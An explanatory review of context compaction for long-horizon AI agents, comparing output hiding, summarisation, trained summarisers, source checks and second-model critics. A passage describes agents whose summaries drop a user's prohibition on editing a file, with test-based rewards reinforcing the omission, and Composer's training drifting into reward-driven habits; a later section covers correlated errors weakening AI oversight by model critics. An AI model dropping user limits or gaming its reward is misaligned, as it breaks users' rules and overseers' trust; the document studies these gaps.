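Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, had already tested hiding old tool outputs without summaries. In their coding agent, tool outputs made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn. Their scaffold replaced each output older than ten turns with a short placeholder and kept all of the agent's reasoning and actions. They compared this with summarising 21 turns at a time and keeping the latest ten in full. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved and the average cost per task.

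| Working model | Full record | Old outputs hidden | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4 ($1.29) | 54.8 ($0.61) | 53.8 ($0.64) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8 ($0.41) | 35.6 ($0.18) | 36.0 ($0.24) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | 40.4 ($0.56) | 36.4 ($0.24) | 31.4 ($0.25) |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0 ($1.12) | 15.0 ($0.55) | 16.0 ($0.50) |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 23.0 ($0.51) | 24.6 ($0.46) | 24.8 ($0.51) |

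Hiding outputs solved about as many tasks as summarising in four of the five set-ups and scored five points higher in the fifth. It was also cheaper in four of the five, partly because summaries made some runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning took 52 turns on average with summaries and 44 with hidden outputs. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop.

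Satish and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026 with newer models on 100 SWE-bench tasks. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 53.7% with old outputs cleared, 53.0% with the full record, and 42.0% with the whole record summarised. Clearing also beat summarising by about 10 points for GLM-4.7-Flash, but the two methods scored the same for Devstral-Small-2.

These results come from coding, where an agent can usually reopen a file that has dropped out of its context. On Terminal-Bench, a set of varied command-line tasks, 11 of the 12 methods Satish and colleagues tried with Qwen lowered the model's success rate by 5 to 13 points. They suspect that these tasks depend more on intermediate outputs than coding tasks do.

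Hiding outputs also slows the growth of the record without stopping it, so a long enough task still needs a summary. Lindenbauer and colleagues therefore combined the two, hiding outputs throughout and summarising only after 43 turns had built up. In a test on 50 tasks, the combination cost 7% less than hiding alone and 11% less than summarising alone. When the researchers moved to a different scaffold, however, hiding outputs after ten turns did badly, and they had to extend the window to 58 turns to match summarising.

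### What each option costs

Using a cheaper model to write the summary doesn't always save money, because providers charge much less for input when a model can reuse its stored computations. Satish and colleagues assume that such input costs a tenth of the normal price, in line with the discounts they cite from Anthropic and OpenAI. If the scaffold adds the request for a summary to the end of the working conversation, nearly all of the working model's input gets the discount. A separate model can't reuse those computations, so all of its input is charged at the full price.

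Let N be the length of the record, p the working model's normal price per input token and q the summariser's. The cost of reading the record is then:

```
same model, same context:  0.1 × p × N
separate model:            q × N
```

A separate summariser is cheaper for reading the record only if its input price is less than a tenth of the working model's. Suppose the record has 160,000 tokens, the working model costs $5 per million input tokens and the summariser costs $1. Reading the record costs $0.08 with the working model, at a tenth of its full input price, and $0.16 with the summariser. If output tokens cost five times the full input price, a 2,000-token summary brings the totals to $0.13 and $0.17.

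The working model loses this advantage if the scaffold sends the record in a new request. Lindenbauer and colleagues did this, so their summary requests could reuse only the fixed instructions at the start. Summaries still accounted for at most 7.2% of the total cost per task. In a similar set-up, even a free summariser would save no more than that, which would do little to make up for summaries that make the agent fail more often.

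Compaction also makes later steps more expensive per token, because the new context no longer matches the stored one. In the 100-task test, summarising the whole record cut Qwen's token use to 59% of the original but its input cost only to 93%. Clearing old outputs cut token use by a similar amount, to 57%, but lowered the cost further, to 71%. Both cost figures are estimates based on assumed prices.

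Ganz and colleagues measured the total cost of finishing a task after switching models. After a switch from Haiku to Opus, the average was $0.75 with Haiku's summary and $0.98 with Opus's. After a switch from Luna to Sol, it was $0.27 with Luna's summary and $0.43 with Sol's. In both cases, the outgoing model was cheaper and had already processed the record. When the switch was from the stronger model to the weaker one, the choice of summariser changed the cost by only about a cent.

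A smaller summariser may not save time either. Neither separate summariser made Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's runs faster on average. That model uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token, so the 9- and 12-billion-parameter summarisers may have needed more computation per token than the model they replaced. Smaller models can also write longer summaries. In tests by He and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote summaries up to 4.6 times shorter than those of the 1.5-billion-parameter version, so each summary took only 1.3% more computation.

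## What training changes for self-written and separate summaries

Models not trained specifically to summarise wrote nearly all the summaries compared so far, and the small models often did worse than the agent itself. Training can change this. A developer can train the agent to summarise its own work better, or train a small model only to summarise. Researchers have had good results with both approaches but have rarely compared the two.

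### How a reward reaches a summary

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and a program scores each attempt, for example by running tests. With compaction, an attempt is split into segments, and each segment after the first starts from the summary written at the end of the previous one. The simplest method scores only the final result and uses that score as the reward for every token the model wrote, including the summaries.

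*Scaling LLM Multi-turn RL with End-to-end Summarization-based Context Management* (2025) presents a version of this method called SUPO. Lu, Sun and colleagues prove that the training update for a whole chain is the sum of the updates for its stretches, treating each stretch as a separate example that begins with the task and the most recent summary. Ordinary training software can therefore handle chains much longer than the context window.

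SUPO has the model attempt each task eight times and compares the results:

```
advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group
```

Training makes the tokens in a chain more likely if their advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the model makes two attempts at fixing a bug. The first passes the tests and gets a reward of 1, and the second fails and gets 0. The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so every token in the first chain has an advantage of +1 and every token in the second has −1.

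The second chain may still contain the better summary. That summary may have listed the patch and the failing tests correctly before the agent broke another file. The first chain's summary may have left out the patch, which the agent found again by luck. Training would then discourage the good summary and encourage the bad one.

These accidents average out only over many chains. Suppose chains with a good summary succeed 60% of the time, chains with a poor one succeed 40% of the time, and both kinds are equally common. The average advantage of a good summary is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2, while the advantage in any single chain is +1 or −1. The average is two standard errors above zero only after about 100 chains with good summaries. Lu and colleagues used 1,024 chains for each update in one of their experiments, so this is feasible but takes a lot of compute.

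An agent that runs out of steps before finishing gets no reward, even if its summaries were good. When Lu and colleagues included these unfinished chains in training, the agents increasingly finished within a single context window, and the attempts that did use summaries stopped succeeding. SUPO therefore excludes them from training.

*CompactionRL* assigns credit more finely. A second model, the critic, learns to predict the final reward from the current context, so training can use the difference between that prediction and what happened. Earlier stretches also get less credit the more tokens the model wrote after them. On SWE-bench Verified, GLM-4.5-Air reached 66.4% with this method, 63.0% without the reduction for earlier stretches, and 61.8% with the researchers' own version of SUPO.

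Even then, the reward comes from the end of the task. *RECAP* points out that the effect of one compaction depends on many later actions and possibly on further compactions. It proposes an additional training signal that evaluates each compaction directly.

### Training agents on their own summaries

Lu and colleagues tested SUPO on CodeGym, where an agent solves programming puzzles by calling the supplied functions one at a time, and on BrowseComp-Plus, where it answers hard questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. The comparison agents had the same kind of training but no summaries.

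On CodeGym, Qwen2.5-32B solved 47.7% of problems using summaries and up to eight windows of 4,000 tokens, compared with 44.5% using a single window of 32,000. The difference is only four problems out of 128, but the agent with summaries could see at most 4,000 tokens at a time. On BrowseComp-Plus, Seed-OSS-36B answered 53% of 100 questions with summaries and 39% without. Some of this gain came from having more room to search, because the agent with summaries had three windows of 64,000 tokens instead of one. Its score rose to 60% with more rounds of summaries than in training.

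One CodeGym puzzle shows what the agent learned. Given a list of 13 students' heights, the agent had to count the pairs in which the later student was taller. Before training, its summary included the heights and a running count of 28, but not which pairs it had already compared. After training, its summary included a count of 41 and the next pair to compare, (5, 7). The summary wrongly listed (4, 6) as the last pair compared, although 41 is the correct count up to (5, 6). The next pair was still right, so the agent could continue from the correct place.

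Cursor trains Composer in a similar way. As Cassano and Rush describe it, Composer can think before it writes a summary, then continues from the summary and a few facts about the state of the task, such as the plan and the number of earlier summaries.

In March 2026 they compared this with a prompted baseline whose instructions ran to thousands of tokens and listed nearly a dozen kinds of information to keep. The baseline's compacted contexts averaged more than 5,000 tokens, while Composer's averaged about 1,000. With compaction at either 40,000 or 80,000 tokens, Composer's summaries halved the error that compaction caused. A news article by Ullah gives Composer's score as 47.3 against the baseline's 44.3 at 40,000 tokens, and 47.9 against 46.7 at 80,000. If those figures are right, halving the error raised the score by between one and three points.

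Cursor was testing its own product on its own benchmark, CursorBench. In describing the result, its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) calls the baseline "separate prompt-based compaction" but doesn't name the model that wrote those summaries. If that model was Composer with a longer prompt, the test provides no evidence about separate summarisers.

Composer and the SUPO agents summarise when their context reaches a fixed length. *Self-Sum* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to choose when to summarise as well as what to write. The agent first learns from examples to treat summarising as one of its possible actions. Reinforcement learning then refines both choices and discourages unnecessary summaries. The trained agent summarised rarely, and did better than agents that never summarised or did so by a fixed rule. SelfCompact got a similar benefit from a written rubric without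 training, so good timing may not always need training.

### Better summaries, or better use of them

An agent trained this way learns both to write summaries and to work from them. *CompactionRL* separates the two by leaving the summary tokens out of the training update in one condition. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with self-written summaries, averaged over three runs, on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

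| Training | GLM-4.7-Flash, SWE-bench | GLM-4.7-Flash, Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.5-Air, SWE-bench | GLM-4.5-Air, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 50.5 | 13.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| Trained without compaction | 48.2 | 12.4 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| Trained with compaction, summaries not rewarded | 54.5 | 12.4 | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| Trained with compaction, summaries rewarded | 56.0 | 20.2 | 66.4 | 26.2 |

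On SWE-bench, most of the improvement came from practice at working from summaries. This added 4 points for GLM-4.7-Flash, and rewarding the summaries added another 1.5. On Terminal-Bench, practice alone made almost no difference, but rewarding the summaries added 7.8 points for the smaller model and 4.5 for the larger. This fits the earlier suggestion that command-line tasks depend more on the record than bug fixes do.

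The rewarded summaries became longer and more detailed during training, while the unrewarded ones became shorter. Composer's summaries were much shorter than the baseline's, so training does not consistently lengthen or shorten summaries.

Ordinary training on coding tasks does not reliably carry over to working from summaries. After training without compaction, GLM-4.7-Flash solved 52.5% of the SWE-bench tasks in a single window, but only 48.2% with compaction turned on. Training might also explain why GPT-5.4 copes better with compaction than GPT-5.3-Codex. Salle and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 may have had more practice at continuing after compaction, or that it may write better summaries.

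Just switching GLM-4.7-Flash to summaries by untrained Qwen3.5-27B brought its SWE-bench score to half a point below the fully trained agent's. A developer who only needs better results on tasks like these could start by trying a stronger summariser.

### Training a separate summariser

In *ReSum*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a summariser for web-search agents by fine-tuning Qwen3-30B on more than 9,000 summaries written by a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. The agents were three WebSailor models with context windows of 32,000 tokens.

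The imitation worked, though not completely. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions, the largest WebSailor agent scored 12.8% without summaries, 12.2% with summaries from the original Qwen3-30B, 16.0% with those from the fine-tuned version and 18.8% with those from GPT-OSS-120B itself. GPT-OSS-120B's summaries were better than the fine-tuned model's for every agent and test, so the main benefit of the smaller summariser is its lower cost.

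Wu and colleagues then trained the agents with the summariser fixed, so the reward changed how an agent searched and used its summaries but not how the summariser wrote them. With 1,000 training questions, the largest agent's score on BrowseComp rose from 16.0% to 18.3%, and on the Chinese version from 24.1% to 33.3%. Each training step took 33% to 69% longer than ordinary training because the agents could continue past the end of their first context window.

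Later results under the name ReSum may not use this summariser. *ContextPilot* (2026) used an untrained Qwen3-30B model in its comparison because the summariser was not publicly available at the time.

SumOne, from Zhang and colleagues, is a much smaller summariser with 2 billion parameters, based on Qwen3.5-2B. Its training doesn't involve attempting any tasks. The researchers took about 5,000 existing records of search and coding agents, divided the older part of each into blocks of about 512 tokens and hid half of the blocks. SumOne summarised the full history, and a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, tried to reconstruct the hidden blocks from the summary and the text that remained visible. A third model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, compared the reconstruction with the original. The reward was:

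```
reward = average of (recall + precision) − λ × (summary length / maximum length)
```

Recall is the share of the hidden content that the reconstruction recovered, and precision is the share of the reconstruction that the original supports. The best value of λ was 0.1. At that value, a recall of 0.6, a precision of 0.8 and a summary at half the maximum length give a reward of 1.4 − 0.05 = 1.35. Doubling the length lowers the reward by another 0.05, so it helps only if the sum of recall and precision rises by more than 0.05.

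This signal is more direct than a task reward because it scores each summary separately, so the agent's later mistakes can't affect it. It also takes less work to collect, since the agent doesn't have to be run to the end of a task. Training took 600 steps on one machine with eight GPUs.

### Trained against untrained, and separate against self

Zhang and colleagues tested SumOne mainly with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the agent, on search questions from DeepSearchQA and bugs from SWE-bench Verified. They compared it with the agent's own summaries, with SumOne's 2-billion-parameter model before training, and with CoMem, a separate memory model trained on how agents behave. In a further experiment, they trained the agents on search and coding tasks. The search scores are F1 scores, which account for both wrong and missing answers, and the coding scores are the share of bugs fixed.

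| Who writes the summaries | Search | Coding | Search, trained agent | Coding, trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (full record) | 0.52 | 0.63 | – | – |
| The agent | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Untrained Qwen3.5-2B | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| CoMem | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| SumOne | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.68 |

In the first two columns, SumOne beat the agent's own summaries on both tasks. But nobody had trained the agent to summarise its work in this way, so the two differed in training as well as in who wrote the summaries. The untrained 2-billion-parameter model did much worse than the agent, so SumOne's advantage came from its training, not from being separate. Training a separate model isn't always enough to beat the agent, since CoMem was far behind it in search.

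SumOne's summaries also beat those that four other agents wrote for themselves, by 0.03 to 0.08 on both tasks. The agents were Gemini 3.7 Flash, GLM-5.3, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In search tests with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in four scaffolds, SumOne did better in three and tied in Codex. The paper gives no margins of error, and some of these gaps are as small as 0.01, but SumOne did not do worse in any of these comparisons.

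The last two columns compare the agent and SumOne more fairly, because both were trained. The agent's own summaries were slightly better in search (0.57 against 0.55), and SumOne's were slightly better in coding (0.68 against 0.65). Zhang and colleagues do not specify whether the agent's training rewarded its summaries directly or only its other work. If it rewarded only the other work, rewarding the summaries too might improve the agent's results further.

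*ReSum* makes a similar but rougher comparison. Wu and colleagues trained the largest WebSailor agent to use MEM1, a method in which the agent rewrites its own memory at every step. This agent scored 19.5% on BrowseComp, slightly above the 18.3% of the agent trained with the separate summariser, but used nearly three times as many tokens. It scored lower on the Chinese version of BrowseComp (29.1% against 33.3%) and much lower on GAIA, a set of general assistant questions (35.7% against 48.5%). Since MEM1 changes how the agent works at every step, these differences can't be attributed to who wrote the summaries.

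SumOne was cheaper than self-summarisation in both of the main tests. The average search question cost $0.038 with SumOne, $0.044 with the agent's own summaries and $0.170 with the full record. For coding, the figures were $0.071, $0.082 and $0.286. These estimates ignore the discount for reusing stored computations. In coding, the agent spent $0.013 per task writing its summaries, slightly more than the $0.011 that SumOne saved, so a discount on reading the record would narrow the gap. The saving is more certain with an expensive agent such as GLM-5.3, for which SumOne reduced the cost of a coding task from $0.78 to $0.64.

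A developer who runs several agents may also prefer a summariser like SumOne because one trained copy works with all of them, including commercial models that the developer can't train. Training an agent on its own summaries improves only that agent, so the developer has to repeat the work for the next one.

### What the reward leaves out

A task reward is an outside check during training. It can correct habits that the agent would not have noticed itself, as in training for self-correction. After training, the agent no longer has this check. When it summarises a user's project, it relies on what it learned, and its summary may be wrong without anyone noticing.

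Training also improves only what the reward measures. Suppose a user forbids an agent to change a file, and the summary drops this rule. If the program still passes its tests, the chain gets the full reward, so training makes that summary more likely. Dropping the rule also shortens the summary, which leaves more room for work. Untrained summaries already drop limits on the agent's actions much more often than feature requests, and a reward based only on tests does not penalise these omissions. The experiments with SUPO, *CompactionRL* and SumOne judge summaries mainly by task scores, so they can't show whether training makes such omissions more or less common.

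Cursor found similar gaps in its own rewards. During training, Composer began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, and sometimes used none of its tools except the terminal. In response, Cursor added rewards for behaviour, including coding style and communication, and penalties for faults such as leaving to-do items unfinished. A developer could likewise add a reward for keeping the user's rules, but would need to know in advance that the rules were at risk.

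SumOne's reward has different gaps. Omitting a 15-word rule barely lowers recall, however much the user cares about it, because the rule is a small part of a 512-token block. This mainly affects rules that the user adds later, since the scaffold keeps the original task description separately. The reward also treats a false conclusion in the record like any other content, so a summary that accurately preserves the agent's mistake scores well. A task reward would at least penalise that summary when the mistake led to failure.

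A reward that seems to measure general quality can be worse. Zhang and colleagues trained another copy of the 2-billion-parameter model using a judge model's direct rating of each summary as the reward. Its search score rose from 0.29 to 0.41, compared with 0.48 for SumOne. On LongMemEval-S, which asks questions about long chat histories, its overall score fell from 0.43 to 0.36. Its score rose from 0.24 to 0.71 on questions about facts that had changed during the chats, but fell from 0.51 to 0.14 on questions that combined several conversations.

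## Which outside checks help, and what each can catch

Outside checks can also correct an agent while it works. The errors a check can reveal depend on what it adds to the context. This may be the original source, the result of running something, a retrieved document, a second model's opinion or a person's correction.

### Tracing a summary back to its source

Comparing a summary with its source can reveal both omissions and additions. To find omissions, the checker starts from the source and looks for each important item in the summary. The small model that preserved more than 90% of users' constraints did this by reading the users' messages. To find additions, the checker starts from the summary and looks in the source for a basis for each statement.

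*Prune the Summary, Not the History* introduced source-judged compaction, a check for additions, in October 2026. Many additions start with the summary prompt. Of 29 summary prompts from existing agent programs, 21 include a request for decisions or next steps, so the model has to write plans as well as facts. In 667 summaries by GPT-5.6 Luna, up to 3.4% of exact identifiers and up to 67.7% of to-do items had no basis in the tool outputs or the previous summary.

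The method adds three steps after the summary:

1. The agent's usual summariser writes a summary as a list of entries under headings.
2. For each entry, a keyword search finds the most relevant passages in the tool outputs.
3. A judge model reads all the entries with these passages and the previous accepted summary. For each entry, it estimates the probability that some of the information came from either source.
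4. The scaffold deletes every entry that scores below 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged. The agent continues from this shorter summary, which also serves as a source at the next compaction.

The judge is Jev-1.13, a model that returns probabilities instead of text. In one task, a user wanted a copy of the previous day's habit log, "except I did not meditate today". The summariser turned this into a decision to leave meditation out, so the agent deleted that line when it should have changed the answer to "no". The agent failed in two of three runs. Jev scored the summariser's entry 0.15, and the scaffold removed it. The agent then worked from the user's original request and succeeded in all three runs.

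The tests used 168 tasks in simulated apps (AppWorld) and 95 office tasks (OfficeBench). In each column of the table, one model was both agent and summariser. The figures are the percentage of tasks solved in all three runs.

| Method | AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 78.6 | 73.8 | 75.8 | 72.6 |
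| Oldest steps deleted | 45.2 | 45.2 | 54.7 | 55.8 |
| Words deleted by LLMLingua-2 | 61.3 | 48.8 | 68.4 | 63.2 |
| Tool outputs selected by Jev, no summary | 61.9 | 35.1 | 61.1 | 66.3 |
| Ordinary summary | 64.3 | 55.4 | 68.4 | 74.7 |
| Summary pruned by Jev | 73.2 | 62.5 | 73.7 | 76.8 |
| Summary pruned by the agent's own model | 75.6 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 70.5 |

An older version of LLMLingua scored lowest in all four columns. Pruning by Jev beat the ordinary summary in every column, but its gains on OfficeBench were only five and two tasks. The scaffold compacted the record at 4,096 tokens or fewer, far earlier than most agents would.

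Using the agent's own model as the judge gave worse results than no pruning in three of the four columns, even though it had the same source passages. It was also less consistent. When the researchers repeated the same requests five times, its verdict changed on 8.6% of entries, compared with 2.1% for Jev.

The method checks where an entry came from, not whether it is correct. In a sample of decisions and to-do items, 92.2% of the supported entries and 90.6% of the unsupported ones were correct, so most of the deleted entries were probably harmless. Deleting them may still help because the user's request stays in the context, so the agent can use the original wording instead of a paraphrase. Some scaffolds replace the user's first message with the summary, and in those the method could delete the user's rules, because the judge doesn't count the request as a source.

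### Restarting the agent with and without the summary

A developer can also test a summary by running the agent from it. Min, Wu and colleagues did this in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (August 2026), a study of execution instability. They used MiniMax-M3 on AppWorld, where the state of the simulated apps can be saved and restored.

At each of 590 compactions, the researchers restarted the agent several times from the same point, in some runs with the text from just before the compaction and in others with the new summary. At the first compaction the earlier text was the full record, while at later ones it began with the previous summary. Each run lasted up to five actions. The researchers counted actions that the apps rejected with an error and actions that repeated an earlier tool call.

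With the summary, the agent's first action produced an error 10.8 percentage points more often. Repeated calls rose by 3.1 points at the first action and by more at the second. The agent also had trouble recognising that it had finished. At the point where a run had ended, it stopped in 66.6% of samples with the full record, 44.6% with a summary from a 2,000-token budget, and 77.2% with only the most recent steps within the same budget. The higher rate with recent steps alone suggests that the summaries obscured what had just happened.

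Min and colleagues then used these differences to improve the summary prompt. They scored each summary s by the extra errors and repetitions it caused:

```
harm(s) = average bad actions with s − average bad actions with the earlier text
```

The researchers generated three summaries for each of 12 compactions and kept the best and the worst. MiniMax-M3 received these pairs, with no information about what the agent had done afterwards, and wrote five new versions of the prompt. The researchers ran the agent twice on each development task and chose the version with which it solved the most tasks both times.

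On the 168 test tasks, the new prompt raised average success from 71.4% to 77.1%, compared with 85.7% for the full record. With another model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, it raised success from 46.1% to 84.5%, slightly above the 82.7% for the full record. The original prompt suited Kimi badly, which probably explains much of this large gain.

This check misses any harm that doesn't cause an error or a repetition. For example, an agent may send the wrong amount to the right person without causing either. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, a follow-up by Min, Wu and colleagues (September 2026), avoids part of this problem by running each restart to the end of the task. Across 197 compactions, with nine runs under each condition, 151 summaries made the remaining work longer on average, but only 11 lowered the chance of success by more than 50 percentage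 points.

Even in the runs that originally failed, 43 of 67 summaries made no difference to the chance of success. Blaming every summary in a failed run would therefore be wrong most of the time, and a reward based only on the final result has the same problem.

The researchers used the harmful cases to revise the prompt. The share of AppWorld tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved in all three runs then rose from 68.5% to 79.8%, about the same as with the full record (78.6%). In simulated customer service, the share rose from 55.0% to 62.5%, still well below the 72.5% with the full record.

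Restarts work better for developing a prompt than for checking a live summary. A simulated app can return to an earlier state, but an agent can't unsend a real email to find out what it would have done with a different summary.

### Programs, tests and search results

Tools can check drafts as well as summaries. In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) let models look up their answers on Google, or run the programs they had written, before revising. For a factual question, the model wrote a search query, received up to 400 characters from the top result, criticised its answer and wrote a new one. The researchers repeated the test with the same prompts but no tool. The table gives ChatGPT's percentage of correct answers.

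| Test | Tool | First answer | Revised without the tool | Revised with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ (factual questions) | Search | 51.8 | 55.2 | 62.0 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | Search | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
| HotpotQA (questions combining several facts) | Search | 32.7 | 33.1 | 40.3 |
| GSM8K (maths) | Python | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
| TabMWP (maths with tables) | Python | 75.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 |

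Search added about seven points more than revision alone on two of the factual tests. In mathematics, running the program added only one or two points, and most of the gain came from revision without the tool. A search result can supply a fact the model doesn't have. An interpreter can reveal a crash or an implausible result, but a program that adds where it should subtract still runs normally.

A program test adds the expected result, so it can expose this kind of mistake if that result is right. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) compared a benchmark's own tests with tests the models wrote themselves. Models solved more problems when they revised their programs using the benchmark's tests. When they used their own tests, their scores on basic problems sometimes fell below those of their first drafts. A model that misinterprets a task may write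 tests with the same error, then change a correct program to pass them. With self-written tests, only the program's output comes from outside the model, which also supplies the expected result.

*Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) kept the test's expected results but replaced running each candidate program with a model's prediction of its output. Selecting programs by these predictions worked only slightly worse than selecting them by real runs. A reliable expected result may therefore matter more than running the code, at least when a model has learned to predict outputs well.

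### A second model as critic

A second model usually adds no new facts about the task, only another judgement of the same text. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured what this is worth with 37 open-weight models on nine tests. One model solved a problem, and another accepted or rejected the answer. If the solver keeps trying until the checker accepts, its final accuracy approaches the share of accepted answers that are right:

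```
gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right
```

Suppose the solver is right 60% of the time and the checker accepts 90% of right answers. If the checker accepts 30% of wrong answers, 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.12) = 82% of accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points. If it accepts 70% of wrong answers, only 66% of accepted answers are right, a gain of 6 points.

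Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checking answers by models in their own family, and most from checking answers by models in other families. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often the checker accepted a wrong answer. Stronger reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own work, perhaps because they had already checked it while solving the problem. Qwen3 models showed signs of self-checking in 96% of their solutions, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

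Some of the advantage across families may come from the way Lu and colleagues averaged the results. A strong model finds few errors in its own answers because it makes few, but it finds many more in the answers of weaker models from other families. The averaging can't fully explain why models accept similar wrong answers more often, since that measure counts only wrong answers.

Checking helped most in mathematics and logic, including Sudoku, where a proposed solution is easier to check than to find. It helped less with factual questions, because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise the right answer either. For these questions, a retrieved document would be more useful than a second opinion.

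Specialised training can make a separate critic useful even when it starts from the same parameters as the model it checks. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one trained to write programs and the other to predict their output, did better than one copy that did both.

### When both models miss the same errors

A second critic is useful only if it catches errors that the first one missed. Suppose each of two critics misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of errors, so the second catches four fifths of what got past the first. If they miss exactly the same errors, both still miss 20% and the second adds nothing. For cases in between, let p be the share each critic misses and ρ the correlation between their misses:

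```
both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)
```

If two critics each miss 20% of errors (p = 0.2) and their misses have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.08 = 12% of errors. Replacing the second critic with one that misses 40% of errors, but independently of the first, lowers this to 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. A weaker second critic can therefore be more useful than a stronger one if its misses overlap less with the first critic's.

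Different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

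Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this. If the key marks a right answer as wrong, all the accurate models will appear to have made the same error.

A critic that shares the writer's misconception approves the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues found this when they used one model as the judge, with its answers in place of the answer key. The judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answer was wrong.

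Newer models show a similar pattern. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how correlated errors were among 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1. On a mixture of tests, the correlation averaged 0.53 for models from the same company and 0.46 for models from different ones. Chen did not test whether models also overlook the errors they tend to make. If they do, and critics' misses are as correlated as their errors, two critics that each miss 20% of errors would both miss 12.4% of them if they came from the same company and 11.3% if they came from different ones. Choosing a critic from another company would then help very little.

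Adding more models has a limit as well. On MATH-500, all 67 models in a larger comparison failed the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), so no vote or selection among their answers could exceed 94.8% accuracy. A critic that helps write a new answer could in principle do better, because it isn't limited to those answers.

The right answer may also be hard to pick out even when one of several models gives it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

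Shared errors also affect forecasts and code. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as would be expected if their errors were independent.

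### A person's correction

A person can tell the model what they wanted, information that no tool or second model has. Their feedback can show that the model answered the wrong question, followed a rule too literally or treated a minor request as the main one. In RefineBench, most larger models could supply missing items when reviewers' checklists named them.

Even after someone corrects it, a model may keep following the faulty draft or lack the source it needs to fix the error. People can correct only the errors they see, and they usually notice that a summary has lost an instruction only after the agent has violated that instruction.

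### False alarms, empty passes and cost

A check can be wrong. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tested models as checkers on 1,000 graded olympiad solutions. With several prompts combined, GPT-OSS-120B missed 14% of faulty proofs and wrongly rejected 14% of sound ones. Stricter prompts reduced missed errors but increased false alarms.

False alarms matter most when the first drafts are good. If 80 of 100 proofs are sound, a checker with these error rates flags about 17 of the 20 faulty proofs and 11 of the 80 sound ones. About two in five of its warnings are false, and a model that acts on them all may introduce errors into correct proofs.

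A draft can also pass a check without improving. In one part of *CRITIC*, ChatGPT revised its text using toxicity scores from an outside service. The estimated chance that at least one of 25 texts would be toxic fell from 19% to 4%, but the same service produced that estimate. The model may have removed offensive content, or only the words the service penalises. Similarly, the coding agents that had seen earlier test results more often broke something those tests didn't cover.

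The checks differ greatly in the money, computation and time they require. Jev's source checks cost between $1.20 and $1.50 per thousand tasks, and shorter summaries slightly reduced the agents' own token use. The August restart experiment needed 4,640 short runs to measure the effect of compaction, though a developer can reuse the improved prompt. Search delays every round of revision, and a person's review may take longer than the model's work.

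| What the check adds | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The original source | Omissions, additions and distortions | Mistakes already in the source |
| The result of running something | Crashes, failed tests, blocked or repeated actions | Faults that no test covers |
| A retrieved document | False or outdated facts | Faulty reasoning, and errors in the document itself |
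| A second model's opinion | Mistakes that the author overlooks but the critic recognises | Mistakes that both models make |
| A person's correction | Misunderstood wishes and wrong priorities | Anything the person doesn't see or notice |
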